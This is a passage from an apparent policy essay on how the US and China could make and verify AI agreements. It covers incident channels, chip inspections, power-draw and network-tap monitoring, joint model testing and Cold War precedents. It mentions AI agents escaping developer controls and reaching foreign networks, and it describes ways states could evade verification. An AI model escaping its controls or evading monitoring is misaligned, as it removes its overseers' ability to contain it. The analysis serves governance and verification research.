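Some honest senders may also be unable to open their logs, perhaps because the logs are on a secret military network. If 10 of the 50 honest senders are in this position, 60 senders will keep their logs closed, 10 of them honest. A receiver that treats closed logs as proof of guilt will be wrong about one in six of those senders.

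The value of a log as evidence depends largely on how hard it is to forge. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the cheap-talk tradition with an approach in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If nobody could forge logs, a deceiver could withhold them but could not imitate an honest sender.

The sender could instead tie its hands by promising to pay 300 in compensation if a joint inquiry finds that someone ordered the attack. An honest sender would pay nothing, provided the inquiry never blames the innocent. A deceptive sender with a 50% chance of being caught would expect to pay 150, which is more than it gains from being believed. But a third party would need to hold the money in advance, since otherwise the offer to pay is also cheap talk.

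Statements between governments about an AI incident are more useful before the damage is done. A government whose AI agent has escaped and is heading for a rival's hospitals wants the rival to believe its warning, whereas one planning an attack would usually prefer the rival to suspect nothing. An early warning can therefore be credible without logs, which is one argument for an incident channel that officials use before they are certain what has happened.

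### The case against the US–China talks

Several people who doubt that Washington and Beijing can reach a meaningful AI agreement reason much as the bargaining theorists do, mostly without their vocabulary. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, advises talking but signing nothing. It argues partly that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which the great powers could count and limit between the world wars. Without such a quantity, it is hard to tell how much a promise changes a government's conduct. The R Street Institute also complained that Beijing sent foreign-ministry officials without technical expertise to its talks with the Biden administration, and that Trump put his Treasury Secretary in charge of the American side.

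The naval precedent shows that even a countable limit needs someone willing to act when a rival exceeds it. Downs and colleagues noted that under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. American officials knew or suspected that Japan was breaking the treaty in some respects, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

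Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, worries about results that sound good but nobody can enforce. His example in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* is the 2015 agreement that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping its own companies. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent. He also warns that Beijing may see proposals for a deal on advanced AI as a covert way to contain China. Even so, he favours talks and wants them to begin with one or two manageable subjects.

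Others ask what would have to change before either government had a reason to keep a limit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposed shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will not accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to use threats to bring about a mutual deal.

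Before the September summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubted that the two governments would get beyond a statement of principles. Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* quotes him as saying that more than that "might also need some accident or crisis". The governments then agreed to set up an incident channel, which on paper went further than he had expected. The same article quotes Trump rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that will see an enormous gain in breaking a limit, so ordinary penalties will not deter him.

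### The conduct that nobody observes

All of this depends on a baseline nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues admitted that their estimates were crude. For the baseline, they suggested using either the situation when governments signed the agreement or the trend in the years before.

This uncertainty lets a sceptic dismiss any broken promise as cheap talk and any kept promise as shallow. Downs and colleagues came close to doing this with the treaties from the end of the Cold War. One of these, START, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40% with no provision for enforcement, a deep cut by either of their measures. But they questioned whether those measures still applied, since the Soviet political system behind the earlier build-up no longer existed. They may have been right, but a determined sceptic could find a similar reason to discount almost any success.

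Analysts can guard against this by choosing more than one baseline before they know the result. Suppose that both governments in the invented reporting agreement had been raising their rates by 5 points a year. Their promises for the following year have depths of 5 and 50 points when measured against current conduct, and 0 and 45 when measured against the trend. Nobody knows which baseline is correct, but the second promise is much deeper on both. Analysts can also look for signs that a promise has disrupted existing plans, such as a cancelled programme or complaints from the officers affected.

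Limits on military AI are harder to judge because what governments would do without them is likely to change. The understanding that Bessent described may require nothing new today, much as the missile freeze required nothing of the Americans in 1972. By 2030, AI systems may be fast and reliable enough to tempt commanders to hand over decisions they would never delegate now. Keeping the same promise would then mean giving up an advantage. The promise might still restrain governments, but the tariff example suggests that without a penalty they would be most likely to abandon it then.

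## Arms-control analysts ask whether the other side could check

Arms-control analysts concentrate on what a government does after making a promise, because a rival can sometimes observe that, whereas nobody can observe what the government would have done otherwise. They hold that a promise between rivals is worth only as much as the other side can check, because a government that keeps a limit while its rival secretly breaks it may end up weaker than if neither had promised anything. After a summit announcement, they ask what an inspector would look at, where, and with whose permission.

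A lack of workable checks can prevent a commitment as well as weaken one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warned in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may be unwilling to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do the same.

### From an observation to an accusation

Monitoring means collecting observations, such as an inspector's count of chips or a power meter reading. Verification means using those observations to find out whether the other side is keeping its promise. A judgment of compliance is a government's decision that the other side has kept or broken that promise.

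Suppose two countries agree to keep no more than 10,000 advanced AI chips at any one site, and inspectors count 10,400 at one of them. Monitoring is counting the chips. Verification is working out whether the extra 400 break the rule or are spares it allows. A judgment of compliance is the decision whether to accuse the other country over 400 chips, and it depends on politics as well as evidence. A government can be fairly sure of a violation and still do little about it, as happened under the naval treaties of the 1920s.

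In nuclear affairs, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. Evidence often falls short of proof, so Baker and colleagues listed steps a government could take before making an accusation. It could ask for clarification, investigate one site more closely or demand a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers.

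Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage of measuring physical objects. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this case with AI, where researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet produce evidence about a model's behaviour that all experts would accept. The contrast is fair for promises about what a model will do, but less so for promises about chips, which inspectors can count.

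An inspection can also show a rival things unrelated to the promise. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected country. The problem may be worse for AI than for missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model.

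The table applies these questions to five kinds of AI commitment.

| Commitment | What a checker would observe | Who would check, and with what access | Secrets at risk | Can anyone check it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Whether a warning arrives, and whether it fits other evidence | Officials at the other end of the line, with records from any victims | Security weaknesses and embarrassing failures | Partly. Anyone on the line can test it, but nobody can show that a government reported everything |
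| Exchange of safety practices | Documents and briefings | The officials who receive them, without visiting any site | Few, if the advice is general | Delivery, yes. Whether the sender follows its own advice, no |
| Joint evaluation | Results, code and logs from the same tests on the same model | Testers from both countries, with access to the model | Few for a published model, many for an unreleased one | Yes for published models, hardly for secret ones |
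| Limit on large training runs | How many chips there are, where they are and what they are doing | Inspectors and sensors inside data centres | Models, code, customers' data and site security | Inspectors could count chips now. Showing what the chips do needs more research |
| Human control of weapons | Rules, training, and the software that links sensors to weapons | Inspectors inside military command systems | War plans and weaknesses in weapons | Hardly at all |

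### Warnings and shared advice

Either government can test an incident channel by calling it. The promise to *use* the channel is harder to check, because the receiving side has to learn about incidents in some other way. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Such a break-in can leave traces on the victim's computers, where the government that owed the warning cannot erase them, so the promise is fairly easy to check for incidents that cross the border. It is almost impossible to check when an agent escapes its controls but never leaves its developer's network, because the escape may leave no evidence abroad.

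A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said both countries would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Lee and Hedlin noted in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. China's government has wide authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. If Washington failed to warn Beijing of an incident, Beijing would have trouble telling whether Washington had hidden it or hadn't known about it.

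Baker and colleagues suggested that an agreement could expect a host government to detect violations on its own territory sooner than foreigners would, and could count its failure to report one as a sign of complicity. That inference would be unfair to a government that had no way of finding out, so domestic reporting rules would make a failure to report more informative.

The risk of exposing secrets depends on how much the sender discloses. Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University as saying that cooperation need not involve core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. A first alert could plausibly leave these out, since it might state only when an agent escaped, which networks it could reach and whether it was still active. But a suspicious government would want detailed logs before believing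 that an attack was an accident, and those are more likely to include sensitive material.

An exchange of safety practices, such as the one on model testing that Bessent said he expected, would be easier to check because it requires so little. If one government promised to send the other a manual on testing, the recipient would know whether it had arrived. The sender would have kept its promise even if its own laboratories didn't follow the manual.

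### Which safety work rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for technical work that the United States and China could do together at acceptable risk. They considered whether joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose national secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software.

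Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas relatively suitable for cooperation. The first is agreeing on protocols, including a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report to whom. This carries little risk because the parties mostly write down what they already know. The second is research on verification itself, since confirming a claim about a system usually does nothing to improve the system. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware and its weaknesses, and a dishonest partner could build a flaw into a joint tool to fake compliance later. The researchers suggested developing such tools in public and paying people to find the flaws.

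Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked harder. A rival could use shared computers or software to build more powerful models. Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can also help improve it, and a joint test may give foreigners privileged access to valuable systems. Bucknall and colleagues still thought both were worth considering, particularly on less sensitive subjects such as false or biased output.

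They compared the risks of cooperation but did not try to rank its benefits. Protocols are safe partly because they demand little, so a government looking for the safest deal could easily choose one that changes nothing. Verification research is a better choice because it could make more demanding promises possible later. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent with their Joint Verification Experiment, in which they worked together on ways to check limits on nuclear tests. An announcement that American and Chinese engineers would build and test a particular monitoring device by a given date would be specific and easy to check.

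### Joint evaluation has a working model

Several governments already test AI models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes their first exercise. In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama-3.1 405B, which the American company Meta had published for anyone to download. They used three public tests, covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages. The teams met weekly and recorded the settings they used.

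Even so, their scores on the mathematics test differed by more than five percentage points. The three institutes exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the answers and how long they let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

The American team scored the model at 82.7 on reading comprehension and the British team scored it at 73.3, largely because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model. The two institutes were friendly and treated such differences as problems to solve, but between rivals a nine-point gap could look like cheating. A government that wanted its own model to seem harmless would also have a reason to put less effort into testing it.

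The network has run larger exercises since. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested AI agents. The UK led the work on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages. The languages included Mandarin, but neither China nor the United States is listed as a participant.

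These exercises show that a specific promise of joint evaluation would name the model, the tests, the settings, the testers and the logs each side must hand over. An observer could then check whether the evaluation had happened. The exercises are weaker evidence that rivals could jointly evaluate their best systems, because the first used a published model and deliberately easy tests, and all three aimed mainly at improving methods.

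Testing a secret model would need technology that protects both sides. One candidate is confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, as Baker and colleagues noted. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such features could in principle confirm that a particular safety test ran and what result it produced, but the versions now on AI chips do not support work spread over several chips. Testers would also need proof that the model they tested was the one the developer actually uses.

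### Limits on large training runs

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Researchers who study AI verification have mostly looked at limits on these training runs, because that many chips are hard to hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024), one of the earlier surveys, focuses on detecting unauthorised development and leaves banned uses, such as AI in nuclear systems, to later work.

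Later in 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that campaigns for international limits on AI, published a more detailed plan, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Inspectors would first locate the chips by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips there and installing cameras so that nobody could move them unseen. Next, they would set aside sites too small to matter. Finally, they would check that nobody was doing a large training run at the remaining sites.

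The last step works like an audit. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun samples of that work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a violation. In an invented example, a site has 10,000 chips, which can work for 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors confirm 6.9 million. The missing 300,000 are far too few for a forbidden run that needs 20 million, but ten such sites would leave 36 million unexplained over a year, which is enough if the operator can combine them. Scher and Thiergart expected advances in training across many sites to make this problem harder.

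They also proposed limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text to customers but not the much larger volumes of data that a joint training run needs. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see anyone's code.

Scher and Thiergart were optimistic about physical inspections, which could begin as soon as governments admitted inspectors. Most other methods still needed years of research. More access could often make up for missing technology, so how much governments can check depends partly on how much intrusion they will accept.

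Baker and colleagues wrote that a complete system of such methods has to establish four things: that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centres. A government that wants to cheat will choose the easiest of these to defeat. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation on three of them and a 20% chance on the fourth, the whole system would catch that government about 20% of the time.

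As insurance, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of checks, each of which could in principle cover all four points:

- security features inside AI chips that record what the chips do
- network taps, which copy data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of computing, such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence gathering

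The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues thought that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. Chips already in use are especially hard to secure because designers cannot easily repair a security flaw in hardware after manufacture. They estimated that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

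### What the tests of 2026 found

Researchers have since begun to test the sensors. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current that a chip draws and built a program to recognise AI training from the pattern. They published 930 ordinary recordings and 680 in which they tried to disguise the work, each five seconds long. The program was 97% accurate on families of models that were not in its training data, but less reliable against some disguises.

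Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what permitted work looked like and flagged anything that departed from it, so the detector needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. These results depend on good recordings of permitted work. If an operator corrupts them, the detector can miss violations without any sign of a fault.

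Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model, and his monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, and inspectors would need a way to combine or filter them.

Measuring *how much* hidden computing took place is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates what an inspector could rule out from power readings alone. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because a chip does some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) With much greater access for inspectors, including the right to rerun declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%.

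Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a network tap that neither government would have to trust without checking. It would compute a short digital fingerprint of all the data entering or leaving a data centre. The inspecting government would receive only the fingerprints, but could later demand the data behind any of them and check it in a secure facility. The operator could watch everything the device sent out. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the tap, but they expect a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The tap would not directly stop hidden computing, and it would work only if inspectors could be sure that no other connection left the building.

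These results are encouraging for early work, and they give Washington and Beijing something specific to develop together. They do not yet show that either government could verify a limit on training if its rival were determined to evade it.

### How many sites would inspectors have to visit?

Until the sensors improve, much would depend on visits. Suppose an agreement covers 50 data centres, two of which are breaking it, and inspectors visit 10 chosen at random. The first violating site has a 40 in 50 chance of being among those they skip. If it is, 39 skipped places remain for the second, out of 49 sites. The chance that the inspectors miss both is therefore:

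40/50 × 39/49 ≈ 0.64

So they have about a 36% chance of visiting at least one. More visits improve the odds, but each adds less than the one before:

| Sites visited, out of 50 | Chance of visiting at least one of the two violators |
|---|---|
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 84% |
| 34 | 90% |
| 40 | 96% |

Inspectors could also return every quarter and draw a new random sample of 10, which would give them about an 84% chance of reaching a violator within a year if the violations stayed where they were.

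A 36% chance of being caught may be enough to deter cheating. If a government would gain 100 points from cheating and lose 300 if caught, its expected loss is about 109, slightly more than the gain. If the penalty were only 200, the expected loss would be smaller than the gain and the government would cheat.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one. If they do so only half the time, the chance of detection with 10 visits falls from 36% to 19%. It also assumes that the list of sites is complete. If both violations are at undeclared sites, inspectors could visit all 50 on the list and find nothing.

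Digital records are much easier to sample than buildings. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that if one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The chance is the same however many records there are, so a larger data centre would not need more checks. This is a strong argument for developing network taps.

### Human control of weapons

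Almost none of this helps verify a promise to keep people in charge of military decisions, such as the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen. Baker and colleagues dealt only with computing that occupies thousands of chips for months, and noted that small systems may be enough for narrow military uses. A program that selects targets might run on a few chips inside a vehicle, and a power meter at a data centre would not detect it.

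To check the promise directly, inspectors would have to examine the software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. Neither military is likely to show this to its main rival. Even if one did, its engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. A rival can still read published rules and watch exercises, and its spies may learn more. It might learn this way that a government had openly abandoned the promise, but probably not that a commander had stopped questioning the machine's recommendations.

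A person's presence may prove little about human control, as a recent case shows. Global Times relayed a CNN report that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report described its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the intelligence report with the help of an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review by people found the error and stopped the operation. Because people were involved throughout, the operation could have satisfied a rule that required only human involvement. To verify that people exercise real control, an inspector would have to know what information and how much time they had, and whether they felt free to refuse.

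### When the demand for verification gets in the way

Insisting on verification can prevent agreements that would do some good. Most of the technical methods are years from use, and according to the subheading of Lee and Hedlin's article, the two countries would take a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. If they promised nothing in the meantime, they would have no incident channel for the next escaped agent. An official who wants no agreement can also demand inspections the other side is certain to refuse.

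Some cooperation is useful without any checks. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Soviets had their own reasons to prevent an accidental war, so sharing the designs was worthwhile even without inspecting Soviet warheads.

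Arms-control analysts can accept all of this and still keep their rule. A promise needs more verification when a government could gain more by secretly breaking it or do more damage before anyone noticed. Two governments that both want their emergency line to work need little more than a regular test call. A limit on training runs needs far more verification, since a government that cheated might gain a lasting lead. The objection is therefore strong for incident channels and shared protocols but weak for restrictions on valuable capabilities. Governments can still announce a restriction that nobody can check, but a rival would be unwise to give up anything important in return.

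Negotiators can also make many modest promises easier to check by adding a step the other side can observe. For example, a government that promises human control of weapons could agree to publish its rules on who may authorise a strike and to notify the other side before changing them. Its rival would still not know whether commanders obeyed the rules, but it could read them and ask about any change.

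## Diplomats and crisis specialists count talks as a result

Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for steps such as publishing military rules and giving notice of changes. Many would also consider the meetings where officials work out these steps a result in themselves, even when nobody promises anything.

Their case is strongest in an emergency, when one government has to convince another that an AI break-in was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would do this. An official who tried would need to know whom to call, and that person would need some reason to listen. Both would have to mean the same thing by "agent", and each would need to know roughly which systems the other most feared losing. Officials have to work this out beforehand,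 often in meetings that get no news coverage, because they can't do it all in the hour after an attack.

These meetings do not require trust. R. David Edelman, who directs a technology and security project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that American and Chinese experts talk because they share an interest in avoiding an unintended conflict. He was struck to hear from Beijing that even the Chinese government cannot keep up with AI, as Americans had said of their own government for years.

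### Lowering the risk of a misreading

Confidence-building measures rest on the idea that a war could begin by mistake. If one army sees another's tanks moving and cannot tell an exercise from an invasion, it may strike first. Advance notice of the exercise makes that mistake less likely without reducing either army's strength.

Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, traces how these measures grew in Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and invite observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added measures that the other side could verify, and by 1990 the Vienna Document provided for on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military data. This progress from a mild, voluntary arrangement to an intrusive one in 15 years is good evidence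 for starting small, although Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 probably had more to do with the later steps than anything officials learned from the earlier ones.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the theory to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS. They worried that an autonomous ship or aircraft might fire in a disputed area and the other side would be unable to tell whether a commander had intended it. They proposed an agreement on "autonomous incidents" with rules for how such machines behave when they meet. A country could declare, for example, that its unmanned ships will return fire but never shoot first. Outsiders can see what a ship does even though they cannot read its software, so this kind of rule avoids much of the difficulty that arms-control analysts have with human control of weapons.

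Horowitz and Scharre also suggested that armed forces publish how they test AI systems, but not the results, and that civilian scientists from rival countries share safety research. They acknowledged that if a rival learns to test its weapons better, it will have fewer accidents but also more effective weapons.

Crisis specialists disagree about how much talks are worth in themselves. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that forums for dialogue can sometimes be "an end in themselves", because trust is part of what the parties are trying to produce. The Berlin think tank interface regards confidence-building measures in cybersecurity as tools for preventing escalation, not as ends in themselves. Puscas found that governments were also divided in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Some insisted that confidence-building must not replace a binding treaty, while others, including Russia, treated it as worthwhile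 without one.

### How the SALT talks began

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the missile freeze of 1972, which bargaining theorists consider shallow, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders were harder to persuade on the treaty because they at first saw nothing wrong with defending their cities.

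President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks on missile defence in January 1967. That June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that Soviet defences would force the Americans to build more offensive missiles to get through them. Kosygin was indignant, because he thought offensive weapons were immoral and defensive weapons saved lives. The two governments announced in July 1968 that they would open talks, but the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia the next month and Johnson called off the opening.

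The delegations finally met in Helsinki in November 1969. They spent five weeks explaining how each side thought about nuclear war and settling which subjects to negotiate. They did not agree on any limits, so a newspaper could fairly have called the round "talks about talks". Thirty months later, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that limited each country to two missile-defence sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

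Talks were only part of the reason Moscow changed its mind. In August 1969 the US Senate had kept an American missile-defence programme alive by the vice-president's casting vote, which gave Soviet leaders reason to fear losing a race. A bargaining theorist would say that fear mattered most, but it could equally have led Moscow to build a bigger system of its own. The earlier discussions had supplied an argument that both countries would be safer with fewer defences, and by 1972 the Soviet government was acting on it.

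### What the yearly naval reviews did

American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed one another through the late 1960s, and their ships sometimes bumped into each other. Washington proposed talks in March 1968 and Moscow accepted in November 1970. After two rounds, the heads of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it required commanders to stay out of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. It did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet. It also required the two sides to meet every year to review their compliance. The first meeting led to a protocol in May 1973 that protected non-military ships from simulated attacks.

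The most serious early test of the reviews came in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, due in Moscow on 12 May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets might then claim the Americans had broken the agreement and that it needed renegotiating. He also pointed out that the review was the place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish hospitality, which annoyed their hosts, who kept reminding them that the Soviet navy had not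 invaded Afghanistan.

In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". After the Soviets complained, the Americans had also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said there were far fewer incidents than in the 1960s and early 1970s. He was praising an arrangement his own department ran, and the number of incidents might have fallen anyway. His account is still better evidence than a general claim of improved trust, because it links specific complaints to changes on both sides.

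Eleven other NATO members eventually signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports that American and Russian officers were still holding the yearly consultations in May 2021.

The reviews gave officers something definite to discuss, because they could compare the year's conduct with written rules. A US–China AI dialogue has no such rules yet. The format doesn't guarantee success, either. The United States and China signed agreements on maritime and air safety in 1998 and 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents between their forces continued.

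### Principles first, details later

Two American scholars found that Chinese negotiators seek agreement on general principles first and leave the details for later. Lucian Pye interviewed business people for "Chinese Commercial Negotiating Style" (1982). The Americans tended to treat the opening statements of principle as a ritual before the real bargaining, and were surprised when their Chinese partners later accused them of violating the spirit of those statements. Richard Solomon, who had worked on China policy in the White House, studied official talks from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. In "Chinese Negotiating Behavior" (1999), he wrote that Chinese officials secured a principle early, tested the other side's patience at length, and then settled the details quickly once they had decided to reach a deal.

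In the joint communiqué with China of August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but gave no schedule or figures. American officials have treated that intention as dependent on China's peaceful conduct towards the island. The statement would score poorly on the test of specificity, but Beijing has treated it as a promise for more than 40 years and has protested against later sales as violations.

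Pye and Solomon wrote mainly about China under Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, and from the American point of view. Their findings support a reasonable guess about today's AI talks but can't show what Xi's officials intend.

Chinese officials call what leaders agree at summits *gongshi*, usually translated as "consensus" or "common understanding". The word normally means a direction that leaders have set and their ministries must then turn into arrangements. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described the practical effect in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. He said even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage.

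Chinese participants have described modest aims for the talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University helped start an unofficial AI dialogue with Brookings in 2019. In the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), she said her side had wanted a channel of communication, mutual understanding and fewer misreadings. She thought they had achieved these, although tension between the governments had limited progress. Some people in China have wanted official talks to address the dangers in more depth. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, and that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, recommended confidence-building measures for military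 AI, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

So when Beijing announces a consensus to hold an AI dialogue, it is claiming that the leaders have authorised one. It would be unfair to call that consensus broken just because neither country has limited its AI, but outsiders should not report it as a limit either. The two governments can also use the same words with different aims. Kimmel warns that Xi's phrase "secure and controllable" can mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting people from AI.

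### What unofficial dialogues passed on

Diplomats call talks between officials Track I and talks between private experts Track II. Track 1.5 talks include both. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes an August 2026 meeting in Beijing where Chinese government agencies joined the Asia Society and other American participants. Private experts can explore ideas that their governments are free to disown, and they may later take what they learn into government.

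The best-known precedent is Pugwash, a series of conferences at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. In 1964 the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued there that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Soviet scientists were sceptical at first, but some were later persuaded and took the argument home. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in "Unarmed Forces" (1999), credits these contacts with helping to change Soviet policy. If he is right, the change took years, since Kosygin was still rejecting the argument at Glassboro.

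Brookings and Tsinghua had held 11 rounds of their dialogue by January 2025. The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. They also agreed that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American side, noted with pride that Biden and Xi endorsed this principle three months after the glossary appeared. The experts may have influenced their governments, but officials could also have reached such a widely held principle on their own.

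According to China-US Focus, most people in these dialogues are foreign-policy and military specialists, and few are scientists or work in industry. Pugwash drew on physicists who understood nuclear weapons. The closest AI equivalent to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which has brought together leading computer scientists from China and the West since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. There is no public evidence that official negotiators have taken up the proposal.

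Unofficial experts may also be too hopeful about what governments will do. Kimmel asked former participants in official US–China talks and current participants in Track II dialogues on AI to rate 12 possible subjects for an official AI dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects more than a 50% chance of meaningful progress, nuclear risk and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly everything. The officials had seen more talks fail, which probably makes them better judges of feasibility, though it may also have made them too pessimistic about a new subject.

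### What experts wanted from the November round

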